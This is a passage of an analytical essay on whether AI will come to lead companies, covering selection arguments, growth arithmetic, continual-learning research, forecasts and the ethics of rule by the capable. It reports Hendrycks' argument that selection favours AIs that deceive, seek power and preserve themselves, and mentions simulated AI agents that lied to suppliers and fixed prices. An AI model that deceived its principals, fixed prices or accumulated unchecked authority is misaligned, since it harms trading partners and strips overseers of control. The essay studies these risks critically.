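Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, tells a more detailed story about companies. Software that recommends business decisions becomes so good that managers let it direct their staff and settle disputes, and in some firms it replaces the chief executive. Companies that do not automate their decisions fall behind. The automated ones trade mostly with one another, faster than any bank or regulator can follow, and form what Critch calls a "production web". Eventually even their boards cannot tell whether the companies are serving people or merely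 placating them.

Critch then retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks automating themselves to keep up, and both versions end the same way. He compares this to friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and he catches up, and it hardly matters who walks in front. Similarly, persuading one company to keep its human managers would not change much, because its competitors would continue without it.

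In both of these versions, competition selects among organisations. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies the idea to the AI systems themselves. Natural selection requires that individuals differ, that later versions resemble earlier ones, and that the differences affect how widely each kind spreads. Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet all three conditions because companies will customise them differently, base new ones on old ones, and copy those that perform best.

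Hendrycks expects a company to check its AI's decisions carefully at first, then stop checking after months without a mistake. The company later lets the AI use its bank accounts and hire and fire staff. He also expects some companies to replace the instruction "don't break the law" with "don't get caught breaking the law", which leaves the AI with more ways to make money. He concludes that the most successful systems will tend to deceive people, seek power and preserve themselves. His is the only one of the three versions that predicts what sort of AI would end up in charge.

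The business simulations give this prediction only mixed support, since the agents that lied and fixed prices did not always earn the most.

### Breeding, resistance and bargaining

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development meets the minimum conditions for natural selection. They argue that it need not produce selfish systems, which put their own survival first, because people choose which systems to copy. They compare this to the domestication of animals, where breeders can select for obedience. Selection by people can still be unsafe, since an army could select aggressive systems.

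Boudry and Friederich also cite technologies that became safer in competitive markets. Airlines compete partly on safety, and an accident can ruin an airline. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed security failures and led to expensive settlements that contributed to the company's bankruptcy. They concede that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, because it has far more uses and its own engineers often cannot explain its behaviour. They also agree with Hendrycks about AI systems that copy themselves without human supervision, which they call "going feral". Boudry returned to the subject in Quillette with *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), where he also rejects the common argument that AI would seek power because almost any goal is easier to reach with more of it.

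Domestication is a good argument against the prediction that AI will be selfish, but a much weaker one against the prediction that AI will lead organisations, because a company would be more willing to put an obedient and reliable AI in charge than a treacherous one. If developers succeed in breeding obedient and reliable systems, they will remove one of the best reasons for keeping a human chief executive.

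Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes things worse. In their scenario, each loss of human influence leads to another, and society moves towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Jedlička expects people to react before then, since they respond to what they believe is coming as well as to what has happened. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. A widespread belief that AI is about to take over management could likewise set off strikes, boycotts or new laws while most managers are still human.

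Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and resist. They reply that companies which profit from AI will use their money to influence politics and public opinion, making resistance harder. Amazon's warehouses fit both views, since managers resisted the staffing software while planners at the company wanted to enforce it. In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit also complains that some readers follow the economic argument but avoid its implications for states and culture.

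Another criticism is that an AI chief executive that truly served its shareholders would warn them if competition was leading to an outcome they did not want, and could negotiate with the AI systems that run other companies. Critch has replied that the shareholders' board might limit these warnings. In this scenario, the AI at first meets the board regularly to check that it is doing what the members want. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to hold fewer of them, even after it explains the risk. Every board would prefer all companies to slow down together, but none wants to do so alone, and competition law may forbid them to agree on it.

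This reply explains how owners could lose real authority without anyone deceiving them, but it doesn't show that they would lose their wealth. If AI-run companies keep paying dividends, the result may be a small group of very rich shareholders, which is a different problem from a world that no human controls.

### How fast AI-led firms could take over

The speed of this process depends mostly on how much faster AI-led firms grow. Let x be their share of the economy, and s the amount by which their yearly growth rate exceeds that of other firms. The ratio of AI-led to human-led business, x/(1 − x), then grows at the rate s. At a share of 1 per cent the ratio is 1 to 99, and at 50 per cent it is 1 to 1, so it has to increase 99-fold. The time this takes, in years, is:

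t = ln(99)/s ≈ 4.6/s

This formula leaves out imitation, so the last column of the table adds it by assuming that 5 per cent of the remaining human-led business also switches to AI leadership each year.

| Extra growth of AI-led firms per year | Years from 1% to 50%, by growth alone | Years if 5% of the rest also switches each year |
|---|---|---|
| None | Never | 14 |
| 2 percentage points | 230 | 12 |
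| 10 percentage points | 46 | 9 |
| 50 percentage points | 9 | 4 |

Organisations led by AI would be slow to displace others through faster growth alone, unless their advantage were very large. If they grew 2 percentage points a year faster, an advantage investors would welcome, it would take more than two centuries. A 50-point advantage would shorten this to about nine years, but few firms outgrow their rivals by that much for that long.

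Imitation matters much more than faster growth. If 5 per cent of human-led business switches to AI leadership each year, AI would lead half of all business less than two years sooner with a 2-point growth advantage than without one. Takeovers work in a similar way, because an investor can buy a slow company and put an AI in charge without waiting for the company to shrink. But boards and investors have to choose these changes, and they might do so because of fashion or a salesman's promises even if AI-led firms grew no faster. In the fast scenarios, then, people put AI in charge one company at a time, and they could refuse each time.

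The formula also assumes that s already accounts for failures. Suppose the AI-led firms that survive grow 10 percentage points a year faster than their rivals, but bankruptcy removes an extra 8 per cent of AI-led business each year. The net advantage is then only 2 points, and growth alone again takes 230 years instead of 46. The formula also assumes that s stays constant, but the advantage could shrink as human leaders got better AI advisers, or become negative if those leaders noticed mistakes that an AI in sole charge would miss. And if laws or customs kept AI from leading organisations that made up half of the economy, its share could not exceed 50 per cent.

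### Badly run firms that survive

Competition favours well-managed companies, but it does not quickly remove badly managed ones. In *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices Across Firms and Countries* (2007), Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen scored 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany on 18 practices, such as setting targets, tracking performance and promoting people on merit. Firms with higher scores were more productive and profitable, and more likely to survive. But many very badly managed firms were still in business. They were more common where competition was weak and where families had handed control to the eldest son, which usually happens after a firm has been running for decades.

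An experiment in India showed why better firms don't always replace worse ones. Bloom and colleagues gave free management consulting to randomly chosen plants of large textile firms, and productivity rose by 17 per cent in the first year (*Does Management Matter?*, 2013). Many of the practices the consultants recommended were simple, but the owners had not adopted them, mainly because they did not know about them or doubted that they would help. Competition had not driven out the badly managed firms, partly because the better ones could not expand. Their owners had no time to manage a larger firm and were reluctant to trust managers from outside the family.

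AI could weaken both of these obstacles. It can tell owners about good practices for almost nothing, and it can provide more management time without the owner having to hire an outsider who might steal. The survival of badly managed firms is therefore good evidence that selection has been slow so far, but weaker evidence that it will stay slow. However, owners who do not trust even relatives with the accounts may not trust an AI with them either.

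### What firms have adopted so far

*The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consultancy McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), found that large organisations are adopting AI agents quickly. Forty per cent of respondents from organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion reported scaling agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The figure for smaller organisations stayed at 22 per cent. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that the survey received 1,719 responses from 97 countries in May and June 2026. Only 12 per cent of all respondents were scaling agents in IT, the most common area, and 3 per cent in manufacturing.

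The share of survey respondents who saw some effect of AI on earnings has not grown. ITPro's *McKinsey says AI is finally paying off for enterprises* gives it as 37 per cent and describes it as unchanged. The previous year's McKinsey report, by Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues (2025), gave 39 per cent, but a difference of two points could easily be chance.

This is weaker evidence against the selection argument than it first appears. Rivals have little reason to copy a technology that does not raise profits, but profits can also stay flat when competition is strong. If all the tile companies save money with AI and then cut their prices, their customers get the benefit, and a company without AI still loses business. The share of respondents reporting higher earnings cannot show whether firms that reject AI are shrinking, which would be more informative. Respondents also judged their own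 companies, and an agent that answers IT requests does far less than one that runs the firm.

No study appears to have tested directly whether competition favours companies managed by AI, by comparing their growth with that of similar companies managed by people. The nearest large example is ride-hailing, where companies that manage drivers by software took much business from taxi firms with human dispatchers. Uber lost billions of dollars before it reported its first full-year operating profit as a public company, for 2023, so investors' money also paid for much of this growth. People still run Uber, so its success is evidence only that competition can favour using software to manage drivers.

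### Why a human head can be an advantage

Some of the people a company depends on may prefer to deal with a human leader. Owners can reward a human chief executive with shares, sue her for fraud, or dismiss her to calm the public after a scandal. Banks that lend to small firms often ask the director for a personal guarantee, and an AI has no personal assets to back one. A customer signing a ten-year contract may want to meet the person promising to keep it.

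Insurers also have reason to be cautious because firms run by the same AI model could fail together. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1 per cent chance of a disastrous decision in any year. If their leaders make mistakes independently, an insurer can expect about ten disasters a year and will very rarely see more than twenty. If the same model runs all 1,000 and has one hidden flaw, the long-run average could still be ten a year, but all 1,000 disasters might come in a single year. Few insurers could pay for that, so they might charge more for firms run by a popular model, at least until they had some years of claims to study.

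These preferences do more to keep humans in the top posts than to keep them in control. A human figurehead can sign guarantees, meet customers and resign after a scandal while an AI makes the decisions. Insurers are the exception, because their losses depend on who actually makes the decisions, which gives them a reason to find out.

Selection is weaker still outside the market. A slow passport office does not lose applicants to a faster one, because applicants have no alternative. Its budget depends on politicians, who may care more about avoiding a scandal than about speed. A charity's income comes from donors, who seldom see how well it serves the people it helps. Families don't go out of business, and a couple would be unlikely to let an AI run their household just because a neighbour's AI was more efficient.

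Governments do face some competition, though, for investment and occasionally in war. In one of Critch's stories, countries that regulate automated companies loosely grow rich, and stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. A government under this pressure could require its passport office to automate, even if the office itself faced no competition.

### Using AI and letting it lead

Competition can force a company to use AI without forcing it to let AI lead. The pressure to let AI lead depends on how much time the company loses by waiting for a person to decide.

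Suppose a manufacturer spends 30 days deciding whether to build a factory and 540 days building it. With AI analysis, its director can decide in two days, and an AI deciding alone could take one. The total falls from 570 days to 542 if the director decides and 541 if the AI does. Nearly all of the gain comes from the AI analysis, and a competitor with an AI chief executive would finish only one day earlier. Waiting for a person is a far greater disadvantage where decisions are small and constant, as in automated pricing.

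The factory director's delay matters more as AI speeds up everything else. If robots could build the factory in 20 days, the project would take 22 days with her and 21 without her, so her one extra day would make the company almost 5 per cent slower. Some of the scholars behind *Gradual Disempowerment* make this point in reply to critics who suggest that leaders could simply ask AI for advice. They argue that once AI systems can hold the equivalent of a meeting in seconds, a company that waits days or weeks for people to decide will not survive.

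A possible solution is an AI that works as an extension of its user. A comment on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* compares it to prosthetic legs, which let a person walk where she likes, rather than a sedan chair, in which others carry her. Such an AI is called corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction and acts as part of the person's own plans. The commenter admits that corrigibility is still a concept, far from a working design. Even with a perfectly corrigible AI, the director would still need one day to decide, and her competitors might not wait for her.

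## Whether continual learning makes AI leadership inevitable

Waiting a day for a factory director to think is worthwhile if she knows something the AI doesn't. She may remember that the union accepted the last closure only because of a promise about pensions, or that one plant manager always reports problems a month late. Few such facts are in any database. She learned them on the job and could not fully write down this tacit knowledge.

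Continual learning means lasting improvement from experience after deployment, without the loss of earlier abilities. AI systems are still poor at it, so some people see it as the last big obstacle to AI leadership. They expect that AI will inevitably take over once developers achieve it.

### What a model with fixed weights lacks

A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, the billions of numbers that set how strongly its artificial neurons affect one another. Developers adjust the weights during training and normally stop when they release the model, so a model that has worked at a company for a year has the same weights as on its first day.

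The model can still adapt to its context, the text it is working with. If a manager rewrites three paragraphs of its draft, its fourth is often better. But the improvement is gone in the next session unless something outside the model has saved it. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which people keep their old memories but cannot form lasting new ones. Even with an excellent briefing every morning, a chief executive with this condition would not remember working with a deputy hired after it began.

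### Notes and long contexts

The simplest remedy is to store experience outside the model. An agent writes notes after each task, as the agents in charge of NovaMind did in a memory file. Software then adds the relevant notes to the agent's context before the next task. The model's weights don't change, so it keeps its earlier abilities. People can also read and correct the notes.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measured how much agents learn in this way. In one of its six tests, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar shop database with obscure labels, where some prices are in cents and others in dollars. The agent scores higher if it needs fewer searches. Halfway through, the database changes and some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong. Agents often held on to early false beliefs, even when feedback showed their answers were wrong.

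To separate learning from general ability, the researchers ran each system with and without its earlier experience:

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best average gain, 25.4 per cent, with the full record of its earlier work in its context. At that rate, an agent that scored 40 out of 100 without experience would score about 55 with it. The same model gained 18.2 per cent when it had to keep its own notes. With GPT-5.4, a system that automatically saved and retrieved memories did as well as the full record, but one that kept a playbook of lessons did less than half as well. The best system learned a lot about forecasting sales and almost nothing in poker, where it had to work out its opponents' habits.

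If the full record works best, a long enough context might be all an AI leader needs. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes this view in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. New employees often take six months to become useful, so a model that could hold six months of work in its context might not need to change its weights. But models tend to perform worse as their context gets longer. Someone who listened to colleagues for 1,000 working hours, or about six months, would hear about nine million words, and a record of those words would leave out anything people didn't say aloud.

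### Retraining from time to time

Developers can also collect records of a model's work, combine them with older training data and train a new version. The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don't learn on their own* describes a March 2026 paper in which Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik criticise this dependence on engineers, who have to gather data and rebuild a system whenever conditions change. For example, a company that reorganised in March might have to wait until autumn for an AI that had learned from the reorganisation.

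Keeping all the old data can also be impractical. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, studied this problem at the engineering company Bosch, where models predict when machines need maintenance. The data covered 25 product configurations over five years. Methods that updated the models for each new configuration while preserving what had been learned from earlier ones cut cost-related measures by more than 40 per cent compared with the alternatives. Continual learning already works in this narrow industrial task, where engineers can eventually check the predictions against what happened to the machines.

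A company's leadership is harder to learn from, partly because it produces so little data. Patel roughly estimates that models learn about a millionth as much from each training example as a person does. The minutes from a year of one firm's board meetings would also add very little to a large model's training data. The developer can't include those minutes in the training data for a model that it sells to the firm's competitors. The firm could train a private copy, but might have to repeat the work whenever it moved to a better model.

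### Changing the weights during use

The most direct method is to let the system change its own weights as it works. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites old skills. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network to add one to a number, then to add two, and showed that it lost the first skill while learning the second.

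Suppose a tiny network predicts how many weeks a delivery will take by adding up the weights that apply, one for foreign suppliers and one for air freight. Both weights start at 1, which correctly gives two weeks for foreign goods that come by air. The network then trains only on foreign goods that come by sea, which take three weeks, and this raises the foreign weight to 3. Now it predicts four weeks for the air deliveries it used to get right. Weights of 3 and −1 would fit both cases, and training on both together would have produced them. A large model has billions of weights, but many skills still share them.

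A network can also gradually lose its ability to learn, which researchers call loss of plasticity. In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Dohare and colleagues (2023) trained a network on thousands of tasks in a row, each requiring it to tell two kinds of picture apart. Its accuracy fell from 89 per cent on an early task to 77 per cent on the 2,000th. Resetting a few little-used neurons at regular intervals largely prevented the decline. An AI leader with this problem would remember the company as it was in its first years but learn less and less about how it had changed.

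*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system in which a language model writes its own training material. The model reads a passage, writes down what follows from it, and trains on those statements. It then answers questions without seeing the passage, and the researchers reinforce the kinds of statements that raise its score. The model answered 32.7 per cent of the questions correctly before training and 33.5 per cent after training on the passage itself. With its own statements it reached 47 per cent, slightly more than with statements written by the much larger GPT-4.1.

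SEAL still partly forgot earlier passages as it learned later ones, although its performance on them did not collapse. *STABLE* (2025) adds a step to SEAL that checks each update for forgetting before accepting it. SEAL also took 30 to 45 seconds to test each trial update, and it needed a set of questions with known answers for every passage. A company has no such set of questions and answers for what it should learn from losing a contract.

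People avoid catastrophic forgetting partly because the brain has two learning systems, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains. The hippocampus stores new memories quickly and keeps them fairly separate, while the neocortex changes slowly. Behrouz and colleagues, most of them at Google, used a similar idea in a design called Hope, in which some parts of the network change often to adapt to new material, while others change rarely and preserve older knowledge.

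On three tests in which small models had to learn more and more categories of text, Hope beat the other methods. It was worse than a standard design at finding details in long documents. When the researchers hid a number in a text of about 16,000 tokens (words or parts of words), Hope found it 78 per cent of the time and the standard design found it 94 per cent of the time. A hybrid of the two also scored 94 per cent. These results are promising for small models, but the researchers did not test whether such a model could learn a job over several months.

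### How far AI had got by late 2026

AI companies have sounded more confident than the published results justify. Transformer reports that in August 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he had some evidence that continual learning "is not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the company, predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. But Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel that the lack of continual learning is a major obstacle. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

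Public tests from October 2026 do not yet support Douglas's prediction. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) contains 120 tasks from 89 professional roles, and each task has five linked assignments. One task asks an agent to identify the bugs that affect a company's chip, measure them, repair them, obtain security approval and write to customers about chips already sold. An agent must pass each assignment to reach the next. The models' weights stayed fixed, but agents could keep notes and skills throughout. The best system, Opus 5 in the coding assistant Claude Code, passed 47.7 per cent of the assignments and completed 28 of the 120 tasks, even with feedback and a second attempt.

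For the middle-ranked system, the share of tasks still in progress fell from 62.5 per cent after the first assignment to 8.3 per cent after the last. An agent that fails one assignment automatically fails all the later ones, so this fall does not by itself show a failure to learn. Opus 5 passed 86 per cent of the first assignments, and then 66, 69, 85 and 70 per cent of those it reached at each later stage. Its success rate did not fall steadily, although the tasks it was still working on were probably the ones that suited it best.

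The pass mark is also strict, since an agent has to satisfy every item on a checklist that averages 27 items. An agent with an independent 97 per cent chance of satisfying each of 27 items would pass only 44 per cent of assignments. The low scores are good evidence that agents are unreliable over long sequences of work, but weaker evidence about learning. The researchers did not also run the same agents with their notes wiped before each task, which they would have to do to measure learning. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) makes a similar comparison, running agents through 100 related jobs with and without the skills they have accumulated. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) examines whether experience from one machine-learning project helps an agent with the next.

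### Patel's case and the replies

In June 2025, Patel made the best-known case for the importance of continual learning in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (Patel, 2025). He reported spending more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to help produce his podcast. They were moderately good at simple jobs such as tidying transcripts, but they did not improve, so he still hired people. He thinks people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and make small improvements as they practise.

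Patel compares working with a language model to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt. A student tries once, makes a mistake and leaves. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the instructions and tries to play. No instructions would be good enough, because playing the saxophone depends on tacit knowledge. Patel had a similar problem with Claude Code, which sometimes undid an improvement they had worked out together because its summary of the session left out the reason for it.

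One reply is that a person can do the learning for the AI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, writes that once the technology is ready and he has worked out how to make AI do something, the problem is solved for good. This is convincing for transcripts, which are much the same every week, but less so for leadership, because one crisis may have little in common with the next and somebody would have to work out each new solution.

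Developers are betting that training on millions of tasks with checkable answers will make a model so good at solving problems that it can learn whatever it needs within a session. Patel objects that this training works best when a model can attempt the same task thousands of times in parallel. It can do this with a programming exercise, but not with building a business or winning an election, where the result may take years and nobody can rerun the events. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), he adds that if models will soon learn on the job, there is little point in teaching them to use spreadsheets and web browsers beforehand.

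The business simulations are partial evidence against Patel's argument. In its best run, Claude Fable 5 ran NovaMind profitably for 500 days using notes, while its weights stayed fixed, so an AI can do a good deal of management without human-like learning. But NovaMind had no staff whose habits and grudges the model needed to learn.

### The argument for inevitability

Patel does not claim that AI will inevitably lead organisations. He does argue that an AI able to learn on the job could soon become superhuman, because its copies would do many different jobs and combine what they learned. With two further assumptions, one about leadership and one about appointments, this becomes an argument for inevitability:

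1. Good leadership rests on tacit knowledge.
2. Continual learning will give AI this knowledge.
3. Copies of an AI will pool what each of them learns.
4. AI will therefore become better than every human leader.
5. Organisations appoint the best leader available.

If all five are true, AI will come to lead organisations.

Tacit knowledge matters, but companies regularly hire chief executives from outside who know the industry but few people at the company. If this is sensible, a leader can start without much tacit knowledge of the company, and an AI might manage with less continual learning than Patel thinks it needs. AI leadership would then be more plausible, but it would depend less on continual learning.

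However well an AI learns, it can learn only from the information it receives. An AI that reads every email and meeting transcript will still miss what two supervisors agreed in the car park. Staff may also say less in front of it if they know it remembers everything. An AI may also learn something false about a company and keep acting on it, as the notes in the database test suggest.

Pooling is most realistic within one organisation. A supermarket chain could put a copy of the same AI in each of its fifty branches and share the lessons overnight, which fifty human managers could never do so thoroughly. Pooling between companies is harder because they would have to share confidential information with competitors, and sharing some of it, such as planned prices, could break competition law. Combining lessons is also technically difficult. SEAL's score fell from 47 to 43.8 per cent when it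 had to learn from 200 passages at once, probably because the updates interfered with one another. Some lessons don't transfer at all. If a copy in Leeds learns that the surgeons there accept a new rota with a month's notice, that may be no use to a hospital in Lyon.

The claim that AI will surpass every human leader does not follow from these premises. Human leaders can use the same AI, with everything its copies have pooled, and add what they learn first-hand, for example in the car park. Experiments on people working with AI showed that the combination is not always better, but the claim would have to hold for every leader, including the founder who has known her customers for thirty years and the head of a village school.

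Organisations also often fail to appoint the best leader available, as the Swedish data showed, and competition between companies corrects these mistakes slowly, if at all. Whether organisations appoint the best leader matters less for real authority, because a weak chief executive may keep his job but leave the decisions to an AI that has learned more about the company than he has.

An argument with five premises can be weak even when each premise is fairly likely. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all five were true would be only about 33 per cent. AI leadership could also come about in other ways, so its overall probability could be higher, but the argument would fall far short of showing that it is inevitable.

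### How many decisions it takes to learn

Suppose an AI wants to know which of two ways of reorganising a sales team leads to higher profits. The better way has an advantage of 0.2 standard deviations, so the average company that uses it does better than 58 per cent of the companies that use the other. This would be worth knowing, but it is hard to see among all the other things that affect profits. The number of cases needed for each option is:

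n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

In this formula, d is the size of the effect in standard deviations, 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. If d is 0.2, n is about 390 cases for each option, or 780 in total. A company that reorganises its sales team every two years would need more than 1,500 years to collect that many. If 2,000 such companies pooled their results, they would have enough cases in less than ten months, but would then have to wait for the effects on profits.

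Pooling could therefore give AI an advantage that no individual human leader has. But the formula applies to experiments that assign options at random. Companies that choose a bold reorganisation may differ from cautious ones in other ways, and the AI could mistake the effects of those differences for effects of the reorganisation. To avoid this, the 2,000 companies would have to choose at random how to organise their sales staff. Some might agree to that, but few would decide at random whether to close a factory.

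Large effects take fewer cases to learn, about 25 per option for an effect of 0.8 standard deviations. People can also learn from a single case by seeing why something happened. If a company cuts its training budget and its three best engineers say in exit interviews that they left because of the cut, managers don't need 390 cases to learn that it did harm. An AI with access to those interviews could learn the same lesson. Both could be wrong, since engineers don't always give their real reasons for leaving.

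Scarce feedback limits AI leaders, but it doesn't give human leaders an advantage. An executive with thirty years' experience may have made only four acquisitions, and she may have mistaken some of her luck for good judgement.

### A leader that keeps changing

Continual learning also makes an AI system harder to approve. Suppose a hospital wants to be 95 per cent confident that a scheduling system makes a dangerous mistake in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases. It needs about 3,000 test cases in a row without a failure. If the system then changes its weights every night, the hospital will be using a version it has not tested. To keep the same confidence, it would have to run another 3,000 tests each night, or about 1.1 million a year. That is feasible only if software, rather than doctors, can mark the answers.

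A gate like the one in *STABLE* would help, but small losses can add up. If a gate compared each version only with the previous one and allowed the score to fall by half a per cent each time, a hundred updates could reduce the score by 39 per cent. It is safer to compare every version with the one the hospital originally approved, and to keep that one as a backup.

This problem is milder for an AI that learns only through notes. Its behaviour also changes after approval, but people can read the notes and delete a bad one. Nobody can yet read a large model's weights in this way. A cautious board might therefore choose an AI that learns less, which is another reason continual learning might not make AI leadership universal even if it worked well.

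### Inevitable, likely or possible

AI leadership could be likely by default without being inevitable. This means that present incentives would probably bring it about if there were no new laws or organised resistance.

Continual learning would make AI leadership easier to achieve, because an AI could gain experience of a particular organisation as a human manager does. If nothing is done to prevent it, this ability and the savings from leaving decisions to software could make AI likely to hold real authority over purchasing, staffing and pricing in many companies. The case that AI will set goals or hold the top office is weaker, because these depend more on what owners, staff and the public will accept.

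Continual learning does not make AI leadership inevitable. People decide whether an AI can read a company's messages, whether copies in different firms may share data, and whether a system may change its weights after approval. Refusing may be expensive, especially if competitors agree, but people can still refuse.

### Forecasts of human-level AI

People sometimes treat forecasts of human-level AI as forecasts of when AI will lead organisations. Many of them forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Patel has predicted when AI will learn on the job, and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy said on Patel's podcast that AGI is still a decade away. The forecasting website Metaculus collects predictions from about 1,800 people on one question and 1,900 on another. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their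 AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey of AI experts and people with an excellent record of predicting world events.

| Who made the forecast, and when | What has to happen | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI passes a set of tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | A "general AI system" passes harder tests, including building a model car | October 2032 |
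| Patel, June 2025 | AI learns any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person | 2032 |
| Karpathy, October 2025 | AGI | About 2035 |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | AI beats at least nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 |
| Experts, spring 2026 | The same | 2050 |

The dates are more than twenty years apart, partly because the definitions differ. The last two dates also apply only if AGI arrives before 2100, which the experts thought 80 per cent likely. Together, their answers imply about a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050. The institute also says the typical expert seems to be substantially underestimating progress, so its dates may be too late.

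All six forecasts predict what AI will be able to do. The definition in the institute's survey comes closest to leadership, because running a company is a mainly non-physical occupation. But an AI could be better than nine in ten chief executives in 2047 even if no board had appointed an AI to the job. AI could also gain real authority over many decisions long before it met any of these definitions, as Amazon's staffing software might if the company enforced the software's recommendations.

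A forecast of AI leadership would have to address a different question, such as whether an AI will have the final say over the budget at ten of the world's 500 largest companies by 2035. Altman has made a forecast of this kind, predicting that AI will soon run most of a large division of OpenAI, but it covers only one company, and he would decide whether to let it happen.

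## Whether greater ability gives a right to lead

Suppose Altman hands a division of OpenAI to an AI, and it runs the division better than any person could. An engineer there may still ask why she should obey it. The AI's results explain why her employer wants it in charge, but they do not obviously give her a duty to obey it. Philosophers have long debated whether ability gives anyone a right to lead, though mostly in the case of states. They call rule by the most knowledgeable people epistocracy.

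### The case for rule by the most capable

In Plato's *The Republic*, written in about 375 BC, Socrates compares a badly governed city to a ship. The captain is taller and stronger than his crew, but he is a little deaf, sees poorly and knows little about navigation. Sailors who have never learned to steer fight over the helm and drug the captain to get it. They call the one man who has studied the stars and winds a useless star-gazer. Socrates adds that people who need governing should go to whoever is able to govern, as sick people go to the doctor.

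Plato's rulers must be intelligent, love truth, care little for money and have years of education. He warns that the most gifted minds become exceptionally bad if they are badly educated. An AI that lied to its suppliers, as Claude Fable 5 did in the vending simulation, would fail Plato's test of character however capable it was.

In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill made the milder proposal that everyone should have a vote but better-educated people should have more than one. Employers, foremen, bankers, members of the professions and graduates might qualify, and so could anyone, however poor, who passed a voluntary examination. Mill argued that when two people who share a business disagree, one has to give way, and it is worse if the wiser one does. He accepted that in a matter concerning only one of them, that person may decide, however foolish the other thinks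 the decision.

Mill also held that people must be able to understand why others have more votes, and that those with extra votes must never be able to outvote everyone else. He thought that people stop listening when nobody can resist them, so the best position is to be "strong enough to make reason prevail, but not strong enough to prevail against reason".

A company could apply Mill's scheme to an AI by giving it several votes on the board. If seven human directors have one vote each and the AI has three, the AI needs three directors on its side to win. If it has six votes, it still cannot outvote all seven directors together, but it needs only one ally. Mill's limit might be too weak for an AI that is better than most people at persuasion.

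Brennan (2011), in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, argues that people have a right not to have incompetent or morally unreasonable decisions forced on them when the stakes are high. He supports this with the example of a jury that convicts a man after ignoring the evidence, or because of his religion. Brennan says that the man has no duty to accept the verdict, even if it happens to be correct, and that the jury's good work in other trials does not make up for it. Because voters also force such decisions on one another, he would allow only competent citizens to vote.

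This reasoning also supports putting an AI or an enhanced person in charge. Suppose a hospital has 40 avoidable deaths a year under its human director and would have 25 under an AI. Keeping the director then means 15 more avoidable deaths a year, and those patients never agreed to die so that a human could keep the job. The director has no natural right to the post, so she has to justify her authority just as the AI would.

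### What makes you boss

The philosopher David Estlund accepts much of this. He agrees that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better than others which ones to make, but he denies that this knowledge gives them a right to rule. In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), part of a debate with the economist Bryan Caplan, he names the mistake of inferring such a right from expertise and asks the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?"

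Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, argues that knowing best does not by itself give someone the right to rule. If it did, the followers of whichever religion is true could rightfully force its laws on everybody else, including people with sensible reasons to doubt it. He proposes that a justification for political authority must be acceptable to all "qualified" points of view. A racist's objection to equality doesn't count, because his point of view is not qualified. But a person can be mistaken and still have a qualified point of view, so an atheist's objection to Catholic rule would count even if Catholicism were true.

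Claims to superior knowledge seldom pass this test. Estlund points out that educated voters may share some bias that outweighs the benefits of their education. Researchers can correct for race, class and sex because they know about them, but there may be other biases that nobody has thought to look for. People could reasonably suspect an AI of hidden bias too, because a company trained it, outsiders cannot inspect that training, and tests can detect only the faults that the testers had in mind.

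Ability still matters in Estlund's theory. If fairness were all that mattered, he says, a country could replace elections with coin flips, which give everyone an equal chance. He argues that people should obey a jury or an elected parliament partly because its procedures tend to produce better decisions than chance would. The method used must be the most accurate one that every qualified point of view can accept, even if a more accurate one is available.

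Caplan replied on Cato Unbound (2006) that "because I know best" is a much better answer than "because there are more of us", and that appealing to general acceptability comes close to assuming that democracy is right. Mulligan argues that Estlund's objections would also defeat democracy and every other plausible system, since reasonable people can object to any of them. Brennan says he claims only that incompetent people should not be bosses, and never that experts should be, which leaves open who should.

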